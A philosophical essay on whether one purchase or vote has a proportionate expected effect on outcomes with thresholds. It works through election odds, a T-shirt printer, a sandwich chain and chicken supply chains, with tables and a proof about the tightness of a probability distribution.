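Concentrated credence can also raise impact above a proportionate share, as is common in close elections. In *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, Barnett (2020) argues that the chance of casting a decisive vote among N citizens is at least 1/N if the underdog has a 10 percent chance of winning, and at least 5/N if the race is even. He counts a vote as decisive if it breaks or creates a tie. If a coin toss settles ties, a decisive vote is worth half of B, the benefit to the public of electing the better candidate. The expected benefit of voting in an even race is therefore at least 2.5 × B/N, or two and a half times an equal share among the citizens. By Barnett's figures, the expected benefit is at least an equal share whenever the underdog's chance is 20 percent or more.

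He needs two assumptions about how the other citizens will vote. The favourite must be at least as likely to get exactly half of their votes as any particular smaller number, and if she fails to win a majority, there must be at least an even chance that she comes within ten points of her opponent. With a million other voters and an underdog who has a 10 percent chance of winning, there is at least a 5 percent chance that the favourite gets between 45 and 50 percent of the vote. That range contains 50,000 possible results, and a tie is at least as likely as any of the others, so its probability is at least 0.05/50,000, or one in a million. The second assumption looks safe, since Barnett found twelve US Senate races between 2010 and 2018 in which the poll leader lost, eleven of them by under ten points.

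The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, drops that assumption and gets a lower figure. If the distribution of the vote has a single peak, the probability rises steadily towards the tie on at least one side of the tie. That side holds n/2 possible results, where n is the number of other voters, and its total probability is at least p, the underdog's chance of winning. The tie is the most likely result on that side, so its chance is at least p ÷ (n/2), or 2p/n. For an underdog with a 10 percent chance, this is 1/(5n), a fifth of Barnett's figure.

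The same reasoning sets a minimum for the fisher's expected harm. Suppose that her distribution for the threshold has a single peak above 401, and that she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other 400 will crash the stock without her. A threshold of 401 is then at least as likely as any lower one, so its probability is at least 0.1/400, and her expected harm is at least a quarter of a fish. For her expected harm to be as low as 0.0013 fish, she has to be almost certain that the others alone will not crash the stock.

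Other estimates of the chance of a decisive vote differ enormously because they rely on a probability curve for the vote share that is far too narrow. Many authors treat every vote as an independent toss of a coin with the same bias. The political philosopher Jason Brennan applied this model to an election with 122,293,322 voters, as in the 2004 US presidential election, and assumed that each voter had a 50.5 percent chance of choosing a candidate worth $33 billion to the public. As Barnett recounts, the expected benefit of one vote for her is then $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰. If each voter's chance is exactly 50 percent, it is over a million dollars. Under this model, the standard deviation of a candidate's share is less than 0.005 percentage points, so with an expected share of 50.5 percent, a tie is about 110 standard deviations from the peak.

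Neither result is believable, since nobody can predict an election that precisely. Brennan's version gives the other candidate less than a 1 in 10²⁶⁵² chance of winning or tying, although she trails by only one point. Ord mentions a real case that would be impossible under the model. In 1985, control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had almost 2.5 million voters, came down to a single vote in one province.

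His remedy is to allow for uncertainty about where the peak is, which is also what raised the fisher's figure from 0.0013 to 0.36. If the candidate's share is equally likely to be anything from 40 to 60 percent, a tie is one of 0.2n equally likely results, so its chance is 5/n, the same as Barnett's minimum for an even race. One vote in Brennan's election would then be worth about $675 to the public, compared with an equal share of $270.

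## Budolfson's objection: knowing that the threshold is far away

Elections are much less predictable than Brennan's model implied, but some totals are that predictable, and for those a narrow distribution is the reasonable one. Budolfson bases his objection to Kagan on a case of this kind.

### Richard's T-shirts

Richard prints paper T-shirts in his basement and sells them online. They cost almost nothing to make and he doesn't mind waste, so he prints 20,000 at the start of each month, although for many years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month. At the end of the month he sells the rest cheaply to a neighbour, who burns them in his stove. If he sells more than 18,000 online in a month, he will print 25,000 for the next one. Otherwise he will print 20,000 again.

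Someone who knows all this is thinking of buying a shirt. The purchase adds 5,000 shirts to the next print run if other people buy exactly 18,000, and none if they buy any other number. Kagan's reasoning seems to give an expected effect of one shirt, since the purchase would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of adding 5,000. Budolfson says the correct answer is "essentially zero", because there is virtually no chance that other people will buy exactly 18,000.

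Budolfson gives no distribution, but the rule for a single threshold gives a figure for any distribution of the other purchases. Suppose the customer's credence about the number of other purchases follows a bell curve centred on 15,000.

| Standard deviation | Distance from 15,000 to the threshold | Chance that others buy exactly 18,000 | Expected extra shirts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6 standard deviations | 1 in 82 billion | 0.00000006 |
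| 1,000 | 3 standard deviations | 1 in 226,000 | 0.02 |
| 3,000 | 1 standard deviation | 1 in 12,400 | 0.4 |

The top row fits Richard's history best. With a standard deviation of 500, about 95 percent of months fall between 14,000 and 16,000, which is if anything too few, since he has never left that range. With a standard deviation of 1,000, about a third of months would fall outside it, and with 3,000, about three-quarters would. To use either of these larger figures, a customer would have to believe that this month might be very different from the ones before it.

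Still, it is hard to take a chance of 1 in 82 billion literally, since sales could change sharply if, for example, somebody famous wore the shirt. If the customer thinks there is a 1 percent chance of some such upheaval, and that sales would then be equally likely to be any number up to 50,000, this possibility alone adds 0.01 × 1/50,000 × 5,000, or 0.001 shirts, to the expected effect of the purchase. That is about 16,000 times the figure in the top row, which is so low only because a bell curve has very thin tails. But it is still a thousandth of what Kagan's reasoning gives, so Budolfson is right about this case.

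Taken literally, the story implies that Richard would print 20,000 shirts even after a month with no sales. Presumably he would give up if nobody bought any, so the 15,000 purchases together cause 20,000 shirts to be printed, an average of one and a third per purchase. An extra purchase must therefore have a large effect at some sales totals, as extra fish did in the lake, but this customer knows that sales are nowhere near those totals.

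### Two arguments from not knowing the total

Budolfson thinks that Singer, Norcross and Kagan rely on one of two arguments, which he names after their faults. In the Invalid Argument, you know that some number of people will act, within a range of n people, and that n such acts would have a certain effect E, but you don't know how many of them will act. The argument's conclusion is that the expected effect of your own act is E/n.

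All the premises of this argument can be true when the conclusion is false. Richard's customer is practically sure that other people will buy between 13,500 and 18,500 shirts, though she doesn't know the exact number, and she knows that going from the bottom of that range to the top would add 5,000 shirts to the print run. The argument's conclusion, that she should expect to add one shirt, is false. The mistake is to assume that every number is equally likely because she doesn't know which one is right. If we added equal likelihood as a premise, and also assumed that the total and the threshold are independent, the argument would be valid, but the equal-likelihood premise would be false of this customer.

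In the Unsound Argument, you know that the average effect of all the acts is E/n and have no further evidence about the expected effect of your own act, so you conclude that it is also E/n. Budolfson allows that this might be right for someone who knew only the average. A principle of indifference, on which we give equal credence to possibilities when no evidence favours any of them, could support it. But the premise that there is no further evidence is false. We can find out how a shop orders its stock or how a race stands in the polls, and so usually learn something about how far the total is from a threshold.

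Kagan's considered view is closer to the Unsound Argument, because it covers only customers without special information. Budolfson thinks that ordinary knowledge of supply chains is also special information, though less exact than a call from the Friends of Chicken Consumption. Hedden concedes that no argument can show that a purchase has bad expected consequences regardless of the buyer's evidence. He imagines a demon who plants misleading evidence to convince each person that no threshold is near, and accepts that expected value would not count against their purchases. The remaining dispute is over how much people know about actual markets.

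### Buffers

A buffer is slack, such as routine overproduction, that absorbs small changes before they affect the outcome. Richard's surplus shirts are an example. Budolfson's example from the meat trade is meat that goes out of date in a wholesaler's locker or on a supermarket shelf and becomes dog food or feed for other animals. If one customer leaves a packet on the shelf, one more packet ends up as animal food, and nobody further up the supply chain does anything differently.

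Real businesses waste much less than Richard, who burns at least a fifth of his output. Budolfson replies that a buffer's reliability matters much more than its size. He compares it to an election in which voters have very good information that one candidate is ahead. Even a small lead then makes the chance of a decisive vote almost infinitesimal, as the one-point lead did in Brennan's model.

The arithmetic supports him on this. If the threshold were only 300 shirts from Richard's usual sales, but the customer could predict sales ten times more precisely, the threshold would still be six standard deviations away, and she would expect to add less than a millionth of a shirt. If the distance were the original 3,000 shirts and the standard deviation were also 3,000, she would expect to add 0.4 of a shirt.

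However, a "reliable" buffer can mean that there is always some waste or that the total always stays away from the threshold, and waste alone does not lower the expected effect of a purchase. Isaacs and colleagues compare two grocery chains. Frugalmart orders exactly as many chickens as it expects to sell next month, and ProdigalCo orders that many plus a thousand. ProdigalCo always has a large surplus, but its orders respond to sales just as Frugalmart's do. If both chains forecast by averaging the last twelve months of sales, one extra chicken sold in January raises each of the next twelve orders by a twelfth of a chicken on average, for a total of one chicken at either chain.

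Richard is different because he prints the same number over a wide range of sales. A business can't do that for long if its sales drift. If its surplus stays about the same size while sales rise or fall, its orders must be following sales, which is evidence that purchases have an effect.

Hedden also replies that buffers only move thresholds further apart, and Kagan had already granted that thresholds might be few and far between. If a shop waits for a bigger change in sales before changing its order, it will probably change the order by more when it does. The lower odds of triggering a change and the larger effect should cancel out as before.

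This reply is right about the average over a whole interval between thresholds. But the further apart thresholds are, the easier it is to know that none is near. Suppose Richard printed another 1,000 shirts at every thousandth sale. If his sales had a standard deviation of 500, a customer would expect to add between 0.98 and 1.02 shirts, wherever those sales were centred. Now suppose he printed another 6,000 at every 6,000th sale, and his usual sales were midway between two thresholds. The average over the interval would still be one shirt per sale, but with the same standard deviation the customer would expect to add only 0.00000015 shirts. So the reply works only for customers who, as Hedden assumes, don't know where they are in the interval.

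### A sandwich chain with a steady record

Chignell (2020), in *Hope and Despair at the Kantian Chicken Factory*, gives a more commercially realistic version of the T-shirt case. A fast-food chain orders a million chickens a month for one region, enough for 20 million sandwiches. As long as it sells between 19.9 and 20 million, its managers keep the order the same and throw away or donate what is left. If sales fall below 19.9 million, they order 5,000 fewer chickens the next month, with another threshold at every 100,000 sandwiches below that. Sales have been between 19.9 and 20 million every month for ten years.

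Averaged over the interval, one sandwich accounts for a twentieth of a chicken (5,000/100,000), about as much as it contains. Chignell argues that the expected effect of buying one is far smaller because, given the record, a sandwich the customer doesn't buy will almost certainly be thrown out.

Isaacs and colleagues agree that it is below a twentieth, but they calculate that each chicken's worth of sandwiches still adds more than 0.08 chickens. They don't show their working, but a simple model gives a similar figure. Suppose the customer's credence about monthly sales follows a bell curve centred on 19.95 million, with a 1 percent chance that sales fall outside the band in a given month. (The chain would then have had about a 3 in 10 chance of staying inside the band for ten years, so its record is compatible with this assumption.) The chance that one sandwich decides whether sales fall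 below 19.9 million is about 1 in 1.3 million. Twenty sandwiches therefore add about 0.07 chickens, or twice that if the managers also order more when sales pass 20 million.

This is much higher than Richard's figure because his threshold is 2,000 shirts above anything he has ever sold, whereas the chain's thresholds are at the edges of the band within which its sales have moved for ten years. The record also doesn't show that sales stay near the middle of the band. If they were equally likely to be anywhere in it, including at its edge, each sandwich would account for a twentieth of a chicken. Isaacs and colleagues suggest strengthening the example with a record of a hundred years. If that reduces the chance of leaving the band to 1 in 1,000, the figure falls to about 0.01 chickens per threshold. To bring it below 0.001, they say, someone would have to be more than 99 percent confident that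 sales would use between 996,000 and 999,000 chickens.

People can easily overestimate how much a predictable pattern of sales reduces the effect of a purchase. In *Act Consequentialism and Inefficacy*, Michaelson imagines a butcher who buys chickens in crates of 25, orders a new crate once he has sold 23 in a day, and throws out the rest. The number of chickens the other customers buy is the total of two twelve-sided dice, so 13 is the most common number and 22 is rare. Michaelson concludes that buying a chicken there is far less bad than killing one. But 3 of the 144 possible rolls add up to 22, so one more purchase has a 1 in 48 chance of triggering an order of 25 birds, which gives an expected effect of just over half a chicken.

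### Long supply chains

Chignell adds that the sandwich chain's supplier, the farmer and the hatchery will each have their own buffer, and that each may find other buyers for whatever the one below it doesn't order. Budolfson (2015), in *Is It Wrong to Eat Meat from Factory Farms?*, had already described meat production as so many links up the supply chain from the shop that even a lifetime of one person's purchases might not affect it. He thinks buying a steak is more like taking one out of a dumpster than like eating at a restaurant where customers cut their meat from live cows.

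Budolfson's later article uses electricity as an everyday example, rewriting Norcross's passage about chickens to describe 250,000 customers who each use 25 units of power a year. He thinks it is obviously wrong to conclude that one of them could expect to reduce production by 25 units. If a customer turns off her lights, the voltage changes too little for the power company to measure, and the change on her meter is lost in rounding when the company adds up its readings.

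This seems to be a poor example for his purpose. A grid stores very little energy, so power stations have to generate roughly what people use at the moment they use it. When one household uses less, the generators turn very slightly faster, and this excess adds to everybody else's small changes until the control system cuts the fuel. The household's lights affect when that happens even if nobody detects them, so a change too small to measure can still have its full effect on average.

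Isaacs and colleagues make a related point about signals that get lost. Suppose that shops send changes in their orders to the wholesaler by carrier pigeon, and one pigeon in ten arrives. The wholesaler then tells the farm by skywriting, which also works one time in ten. These losses reduce the expected effect of one purchase to a hundredth, but they reduce the expected effect per purchase of a million purchases by the same factor. If large changes in demand do change production, as market data suggest, losses of this kind can't be making single purchases negligible. However, a buffer can absorb every small change and still let a large one through, so this reply deals with noise in the chain but not with slack.

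The cattle trade is Budolfson's most detailed example. Ranchers who own their land decide how many cattle to raise based on their finances, their land and the cost of feed. The price they expect from the feedlots matters least, because they tend to raise as many cattle as their budget allows and accept whatever profit results. When conditions worsen, many of them feed the herd less. Ranchers who lease government land buy all the available grazing permits and graze as many cattle as the permits allow. At auctions, according to the earlier article, bidders are often distracted and sometimes mainly want to show off. So he thinks that even if one purchase did raise the price of cattle by a cent, it would hardly change the number of cattle. Nefsky makes a similar point about farms that produce as much as their space allows.

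Michaelson's Chicken Demon is an extreme case of this. A billionaire who enjoys killing chickens raises as many as the world's resources permit. He sells the carcasses, but he would raise just as many if nobody bought them. No threshold exists at any level of demand, so no purchase can affect the number of chickens. Ranchers do care about profit, though, and Hedden thinks Budolfson considers only the short term. Lower profits this year shrink a rancher's budget for next year, discourage people from entering the business, and may lead some ranchers to switch to sheep. Budolfson's ranchers raise as many cattle as they can afford only insofar as they judge cattle to be a good investment, and consumers can influence that judgement.

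Isaacs and colleagues quote the economist Steven McMullen and the philosopher Matthew Halteman on how one purchase can affect production when most farms are producing to capacity. Most producers carry on when the price falls, but a competitive industry always has some who barely find it worth staying, and they leave. A purchase that very slightly raises the price might keep one such farm open a day longer, which for a poultry farm could mean a day of suffering for 40,000 birds. Norcross observes that slack also runs out. If it absorbs most of the first fall in demand, less is left for the next, so the next threshold should take fewer people to reach. A rancher, for example, can't keep feeding the herd less every year.

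Still, a small change in price might have no effect on herds where the number of grazing permits is fixed.

### What a customer can know

Many philosophers thought Budolfson's argument settled the question. According to Richard Yetter Chappell's blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Nefsky appeals to it in a survey article, on the grounds that learning about buffers can make us disproportionately confident that we are far from a threshold. Isaacs and colleagues report that Elizabeth Harman built on it to argue that eating meat is a permissible mistake.

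Hedden replies that knowing buffers exist is very different from knowing where the thresholds are. Richard's customer knows Richard's sales history and printing rule because the example stipulates them. Hedden says he has no idea, even approximately, how many chickens people eat worldwide each year. He knows that some unsold meat goes to rendering plants, but not what thresholds result. He thinks even industry experts could not say roughly where they are, especially since the relevant ones concern long-run production. It therefore makes little difference whether we use a shopper's evidence or a specialist's.

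Chignell considers the similar point that customers don't know how far away the next threshold is, and replies that they only need to see that their chance of being on any threshold is extremely small. But the chance is also extremely small on Kagan's account, where it is 1 in T and T may be in the hundreds of thousands. To show that the expected effect is less than proportionate, a customer has to know that her chance is much smaller than 1 in T, and that takes some evidence about how far away the threshold is. In Chignell's story she gets this evidence from the steady sales, but real sandwich buyers have hardly ever seen sales figures.

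Seeing the sales figures would change a customer's estimate of how many shirts she adds, but she can't predict whether it would rise or fall on average. Suppose that Richard's printing rule had a threshold every 5,000 sales, each adding 5,000 shirts, and that she knew this but had no idea where in an interval his sales usually fell. She would expect to add one shirt. If his records then showed that sales centre on a point midway between two thresholds, with a standard deviation of 500, her estimate would fall to 0.00003 shirts. If they showed the same spread centred on a threshold, it would rise to about four. Averaged over all the places the centre could be, her estimate is still exactly one.

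In general, a person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she might have after learning more, weighted by how likely each is. Hedden is right that more evidence will probably lower the expected effect of a purchase, but the less likely cases where it rises make up the difference. A shopper who puts the expected effect of her purchase at one chicken can't treat the purchase as harmless just because an expert would probably find it harmless. If she trusts her estimate, she must also allow a small chance that the expert would find that it will cause thousands of birds to be raised. Once she has seen the figures, she should go by them, as Richard's customer does.

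### How small an effect still matters

Even if buffers lower the expected effect of a purchase, Norcross's claim that a twentieth of a chicken is enough to condemn it may still apply. He thinks a twentieth is far lower than anything his critics have justified, and adds that businesses are becoming more responsive to demand as they track purchases by computer. His claim deals well with moderate buffers, and even with the hundred-year sandwich chain, buying a chicken would have an expected effect of about ten hours of a bird's six-week life. But if chicken farming worked like Richard's basement, the top row of the table would come to about a fifth of a second of suffering, which almost anybody's enjoyment of a meal would outweigh. Norcross therefore has to rely, as Hedden does, on customers not having such precise knowledge.

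To show that very small chances can matter, he recalls a physicist who reassured television viewers that the chance of a new particle collider destroying the Earth was no more than 1 in 10 million. With seven billion people alive, a chance that high would mean 700 expected deaths. Those stakes are large enough to matter even at such long odds, whereas Richard's customer has a 1 in 82 billion chance of affecting at most 5,000 shirts.

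Aylsworth and Pham conclude that the threshold argument cannot support a general rule for or against buying meat. They start with Norcross's story of a chocolate dessert containing a substance that people can get only by torturing puppies. One restaurant tortures a puppy for every 10 desserts, so a customer has to weigh the torture against ten times the extra pleasure of having that dessert instead of a vegan one. Another tortures one for every 100,000. By their figures, a customer's chance of causing harm there is about the same as an average American driver's chance of killing someone in the next month, and we don't usually ask people to give up driving.

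Their burger chain gives an answer between these two, because one steer is enough for 4,104 burgers after waste. To justify going without a burger, someone has to think that slaughtering a steer is worse than losing 4,104 times the extra pleasure of a burger. If the chain sold chicken sandwiches, a weekly customer who stopped would save a bird about every other week. So a consequentialist should urge people to switch from chicken to beef, and would object slightly less to beef if growth hormones made steers bigger. Aylsworth and Pham find it strange that such details should decide what is right. In their view, the argument often permits people to eat meat when it suits them, and anyone who wants a firmer rule has to look beyond act consequentialism.

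But in their model the expected impact of a burger is exactly proportionate. The verdict changes from one kind of meat to another because a burger uses a much smaller share of an animal than a chicken sandwich does. A person who shared one steer with 4,103 others and had it killed to order would face the same comparison, with no supply chain and no uncertainty. Their results give reason to doubt that act consequentialism can provide simple rules about food, but they don't show that the odds and the stakes fail to cancel out. Michaelson also thinks that the verdict depends on facts about the market that only empirical research can settle, and he is more doubtful than Hedden that those facts favour the vegetarian.

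Most of the replies to Budolfson depend on there being many thresholds. When slack in the meat trade moves them further apart, crossing each one causes a bigger change in production. But the crash of the village's fish stock means a loss of 6,000 fish, however many extra fish must be caught to cause it. If the lake can sustain more fishing than people thought, the threshold is further away but the harm of crossing it is the same. A fisher who learns this has lower odds of causing the crash, with no increase in the harm to offset them.

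## Inferring the effect of one act from the effect of many

Few people have the figures from shops and wholesalers that would show how far a customer is from a threshold. Isaacs and colleagues start instead from large changes in demand, whose effects economists can measure. They argue that buying a great many chickens ordinarily raises production by a number that isn't dramatically smaller, and that if so, the expected effect of buying one chicken is often about the same in proportion. They agree with Budolfson that the expected effect of one act need not equal the average effect of many, but think the two are ordinarily not far apart for chickens.

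### What a million purchases do

In the United States, 8.32 billion chicks of the kind raised for meat hatched in 1997 and 9.62 billion in 2017, a rise of 16 percent. Over the same years, the population grew by 19 percent and the average American came to eat 28 percent more chicken, so the total amount eaten rose by about 52 percent. Taken alone, these figures are weak evidence that demand drives production, because two things can rise together without one causing the other, and because the number of chicks rose much less than the amount eaten, probably in large part because farms now get more meat from each bird. The reactions of individual companies are more direct evidence. Some warehouse stores set up their own farms to keep pace with demand for cheap rotisserie chickens, and one processor smashed 750,000 unhatched eggs a week when restaurant sales suddenly fell during the COVID-19 pandemic.

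For the size of the effect, Isaacs and colleagues rely on the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk, who estimated that each additional chicken bought leads to 0.76 additional chickens produced. A million extra purchases would then add about 760,000 birds. The figure is below one because extra buyers push the price up slightly and some other customers respond by buying less. In the standard model of supply and demand, the effect of one extra unit of demand is

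S/(S + D),

where S is the percentage by which producers raise output when the price rises by 1 percent, and D is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases. A value of 0.76 means that producers are about three times as responsive to the price as customers are.

McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, expect the effect to be close to one in the long run, because producers who were barely making enough to stay in business leave when the price falls. Many American chicken growers carry heavy debts and work under short contracts with larger firms, so when demand falls, a grower may lose a contract for a season or wait longer for the next flock. This adjustment takes six months to a year. After that, the price depends almost entirely on the remaining producers' costs, so it doesn't stay low enough to tempt other people to eat more chicken. In the formula,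 S becomes very large and the ratio approaches one. McMullen and Halteman concede that the long-run responsiveness of supply is hard to measure and that they have no accurate estimate for this industry.

They also estimate the size of a threshold. An average large grower raises 329,000 chickens a year, or about 900 a day. If the smallest change a distributor can make is to deliver one grower's flock a day later, a purchase has about a 1 in 900 chance of affecting 900 birds. However, the 1 in 900 figure rests on Kagan's assumption that a purchase is equally likely to fall anywhere between two thresholds. The calculation gives a realistic idea of what crossing a threshold involves, but it gives someone who doubts the odds no reason to accept them.

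Barrett and Raskoff (2023), in *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding*, accept that large groups of vegans reduce production, but dispute the inference from many purchases to one. Norwood and Lusk's estimates for other animal products range from 0.56 to 0.91, which is easily enough for large groups to have an effect. But Barrett and Raskoff point out that these estimates are for large numbers of purchases, and that people often misread them as estimates for one. Norwood himself told the philosopher Bob Fischer that "for all practical purposes, expected effects are impossible to determine."

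### If each purchase does about as much as the next

Suppose farms can be expected to raise 760,000 extra chickens if people buy a million extra. That total is the sum of the expected effects of each purchase, given the purchases before it, so the average is 0.76 chickens per purchase. If the first purchase has an expected effect of almost nothing, some later purchase must have an expected effect of more than 0.76.

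Isaacs and colleagues think that this is implausible in ordinary circumstances. Their equal-efficacy premise, which they call Parity, is that the first purchase has an expected effect not much smaller than that of each later one. Write d(k) for the effect of the kth purchase, which is E(k) − E(k − 1), and let m be the size of the batch. If there is a fraction a such that E(1) is at least a × d(k) for every k up to m, then

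E(1) ≥ a × E(m)/m.

For example, if no purchase in the batch has more than twice the expected effect of the first, a is one half and the first purchase adds at least 0.38 chickens. If a later purchase might have up to ten times the expected effect of the first, we can be sure only that the first adds at least 0.076.

The addition works only for a finite number of acts. Hedden imagines infinitely many people who each have a switch. If finitely many flip their switches, everyone goes to heaven, and if infinitely many do, everyone goes to hell. One person's flip can't turn a finite number of flips into an infinite one, so each person's effect is exactly zero, although together they determine the outcome. This can't happen with a finite number, such as a million chickens.

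The case for the equal-efficacy premise is that a million purchases spread across the United States over a week would hardly change anything at any one shop. They would raise total consumption by about half a percent, which Isaacs and colleagues put at fewer than three extra purchases per supermarket, in shops that each sell the meat of more than a thousand chickens a week. (Those figures don't quite fit together, since half a percent of a thousand is five, but five is also small.) If those million purchases would greatly change the effect of mine, then that effect must depend heavily either on a few more sales at my supermarket or on what customers do at thousands of distant shops. Isaacs and colleagues see no reason to believe either.

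They compare two imaginary economies. In one, a million identical shops operate independently, and buying a chicken at any of them has the same expected effect. If each extra customer goes to a different shop, every purchase in the batch has the same expected effect, so the premise holds. In the other, the whole industry is an enlarged copy of Richard's T-shirt business, and a large enough batch of purchases would reach a threshold that the first purchase came nowhere near. They think the real market is closer to the economy with a million shops.

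The equal-efficacy premise does not by itself imply that any purchase has a large effect. If Richard's sales rose by half a percent, or 75 shirts, a customer's chance of reaching his threshold would be about 2.4 times as high but still tiny. So if thousands of businesses like his supplied the whole country, the premise would be roughly true and a million scattered purchases would have almost no effect. But if the estimate of 0.76 holds for scattered changes of half a percent, most shops can't be like Richard's.

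Isaacs and colleagues assume that both dramatic changes and slow, dispersed ones affect production, but they cite no measurement for a change as small as half a percent. Long-run figures give this assumption some support. If chicken consumption rose by 52 percent in twenty years, it rose by an average of about 0.04 percent a week, and producers kept up. Small increases must therefore have had their full effect on average, although in many weeks they may have had none.

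The weaker claim is that a purchase's effect doesn't depend on distant shops. McMullen and Halteman describe large distributors who track sales across a whole network of grocery stores and adjust the number of growers to match. They take this as evidence that the industry responds to customers, and it probably is. But if a few companies each set production according to their total sales, the effect of a purchase in Ohio depends on how many people bought chicken in Texas. The industry is then closer to one large business than the picture of a million shops suggests.

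### If nobody knows the total

Isaacs and colleagues have another argument that works even if a single company makes all the decisions. It relies on their view that even a well-informed customer can't avoid being uncertain about the total number of chickens people buy. Someone might confidently predict that Americans will eat between 9 and 10 billion chickens in a year, but it would be unreasonable to be very confident that the number will be 9.601 billion and not 9.602 billion.

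Suppose first that every total from 9 to 10 billion is equally likely. Gibbard's division requires this even spread. The expected effect of one purchase then exactly equals the average effect per purchase across the billion, even if production changes in a few large jumps.

To extend this to distributions that aren't flat, Isaacs and colleagues define the *tightness* of a distribution, which measures how much of it is concentrated on a scale smaller than the batch. Let P(n) be the probability that other people buy n chickens. For each n, take the smallest of the m probabilities P(n), P(n + 1), …, P(n + m − 1), and call it q(n). The tightness is

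t = 1 − (the sum of q(n) over every n).

If neighbouring totals have nearly the same probability, q(n) is almost equal to P(n), the sum is almost 1, and t is near zero. If most of the probability falls in a peak much narrower than m, t is near one. For a distribution with one peak, t is usually the probability that the total falls within an interval of length m around that peak.

The result also needs a cap on how sharply expected production can rise. Let F(n) again be expected production when people buy n chickens. Assume that F never falls as n rises, and that m extra purchases never add more than b × m chickens, whatever the total. Then

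E(1) ≥ E(m)/m − b × t.

The proof compares two sums. E(1) is the sum of P(n) × (F(n + 1) − F(n)) over all totals. For any number j smaller than m, we can count only the totals from j upwards and replace each probability with the smallest one in its group, which can only make the sum smaller. So E(1) is at least the sum of q(n) × (F(n + j + 1) − F(n + j)). Adding up the m versions of this inequality, for j from 0 to m − 1, joins the small steps into one large one:

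m × E(1) ≥ the sum of q(n) × (F(n + m) − F(n)).

If q(n) were P(n), the right-hand side would be E(m). Replacing P(n) with q(n) removes a total probability of t, and each part removed multiplies a rise of at most b × m. So the right-hand side is at least E(m) − t × b × m, and dividing by m gives the result.

For their example, Isaacs and colleagues suppose that a customer's credence about national consumption follows a bell curve centred on 9.6 billion with a standard deviation of 10 million. She is then about 95 percent sure that the total lies between 9.58 and 9.62 billion, which is far more precise than most people could be. With a batch of a million, the tightness is 0.04. They set b at 2, meaning that a million extra purchases never add more than two million birds. One purchase therefore has an expected effect of at least

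0.76 − 0.04 × 2 = 0.68 chickens.

The table shows how this minimum depends on how precisely she knows the total.

| Standard deviation | Tightness for a batch of a million | Minimum effect of one purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.38 | none |
| 2 million | 0.20 | 0.37 chickens |
| 5 million | 0.08 | 0.60 chickens |
| 10 million | 0.04 | 0.68 chickens |
| 100 million | 0.004 | 0.75 chickens |

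"None" in the top row means only that the result gives no guarantee, and the true effect could still be large. That row requires an implausibly precise forecast, with an error of about one part in ten thousand.

The size of the batch matters more. A million chickens is half a percent of a week's consumption but only about a hundredth of a percent of a year's, and the example's curve covers a whole year. A critic who thinks the 0.76 holds only for changes of half a percent or more could insist on a batch of 50 million. With a standard deviation of 10 million, the tightness would then be almost 1 and the minimum effect would vanish. But someone who is 95 percent sure only that the total is between 9 and 10 billion has a standard deviation of about 250 million. For her, the tightness is 0.08 even with the larger batch, and the minimum effect is 0.60 chickens. The argument therefore still works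 for ordinary customers, though perhaps not for a very good forecaster.

The minimum also depends on the cap b, even though Isaacs and colleagues present the argument as free of any assumption that production responds smoothly. If a million purchases could add ten million birds at some totals, b would be 10 and the minimum in their example would fall from 0.68 to 0.36. But F is expected production, averaged over everything the customer doesn't know, so a customer who has no idea where the jumps are can use a low b even if the jumps are huge, while one who knows exactly where a huge jump lies can't.

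### Where the inference fails

Both arguments fail for someone who knows precisely what others will do. Isaacs and colleagues imagine a TigerMart employee who knows the shop's ordering policy and monthly sales, and concludes that buying chicken there is especially unlikely to matter. She may be right, and her purchase may have much less effect than one at a Safeway. But not every purchase can be especially unlikely to make a difference, because that means being less likely to do so than other purchases.

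Even an employee with such knowledge may overlook that stock carries over from one week to the next. McMullen and Halteman note that if a customer doesn't buy a chicken, the grocer still has one more in stock when the next order is due, and the extra chicken may affect that order or the one after. Votes don't count towards the next election. The carryover argument applies well to eggs in a warehouse that a firm restocks only when it is nearly empty. It applies less well to fresh meat that a shop throws away after a few days, and not at all to Richard, who gets rid of his surplus every month and starts again from 20,000.

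A single decision-maker for the whole market can break the equal-efficacy premise, but the argument from uncertainty still applies if customers don't know the total. A link between the threshold and the total can instead break the argument from uncertainty, because the proof about tightness assumes that the number of chickens other people buy is no evidence about how production responds. The formula that Isaacs and colleagues' imaginary predictor violated makes the same assumption. Their equal-efficacy argument doesn't need it, since the million effects add up to E(m) in any case.

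Barrett and Raskoff give a more realistic example of such a link than a predictor. A grocery store sells about 9,750 chickens a month, orders 10,000, and will cut its order by 500 only if sales fall below 9,500. A customer knows that sales will stay between 9,600 and 9,900 unless there is a shock, and she puts the chance of a shock at 1 percent. Her chance of causing the cut is then 1 in 50,000, so her expected effect is a hundredth of a chicken. This resembles Budolfson's example, but suppose she knows none of these numbers. She may still know that the store bases its orders on a forecast of its own sales, that the forecast is usually good, and that only a large error will change the store's plans. Then she has reason to think that total sales are some way from the threshold, even if she has no idea what either number is. If the forecast is typically wrong by 100 chickens and the threshold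 is 250 away from it, a bell curve gives an expected effect of about 0.09 chickens, however large she thinks the store is.

This is a good objection to the claim that ignorance alone makes the odds 1 in T. But if every store worked this way and its forecasts didn't follow its sales, a few extra purchases at each would have about a tenth of a proportionate effect, and so would the million as a whole. Barrett and Raskoff accept that large groups do reduce production, so they have to say either that the estimate of 0.76 fails for changes as small as a few chickens per store, or that forecasts do follow sales, in which case each purchase also changes later orders.

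They also argue that slack compounds at each link in the supply chain. Supermarkets throw away an estimated 4.5 percent of fresh meat, and in North America and Oceania, 13 percent of the meat that farms produce is wasted before it reaches customers. These figures measure the amount of slack, not how orders respond to sales. McMullen and Halteman add that waste may even be a sign that a store has been ordering too much and is close to cutting back.

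The carrier pigeon example from Isaacs and colleagues answers the compounding argument when the losses are random. If each of a thousand signals has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the farm, at least one is almost certain to arrive, so a large group may seem effective even when one person doesn't. But the expected number that arrive is ten, which is still 1 in 100 per purchase.

One of the journal's referees objected that the staff behind the meat counter would plainly do nothing differently if a customer had never turned up. Isaacs and colleagues accept that this is probably true, perhaps more than 99.9 percent of the time. They reply that we can't use such intuitions to tell a very small chance from a negligible one, since psychologists have found that people often round small probabilities down to zero.

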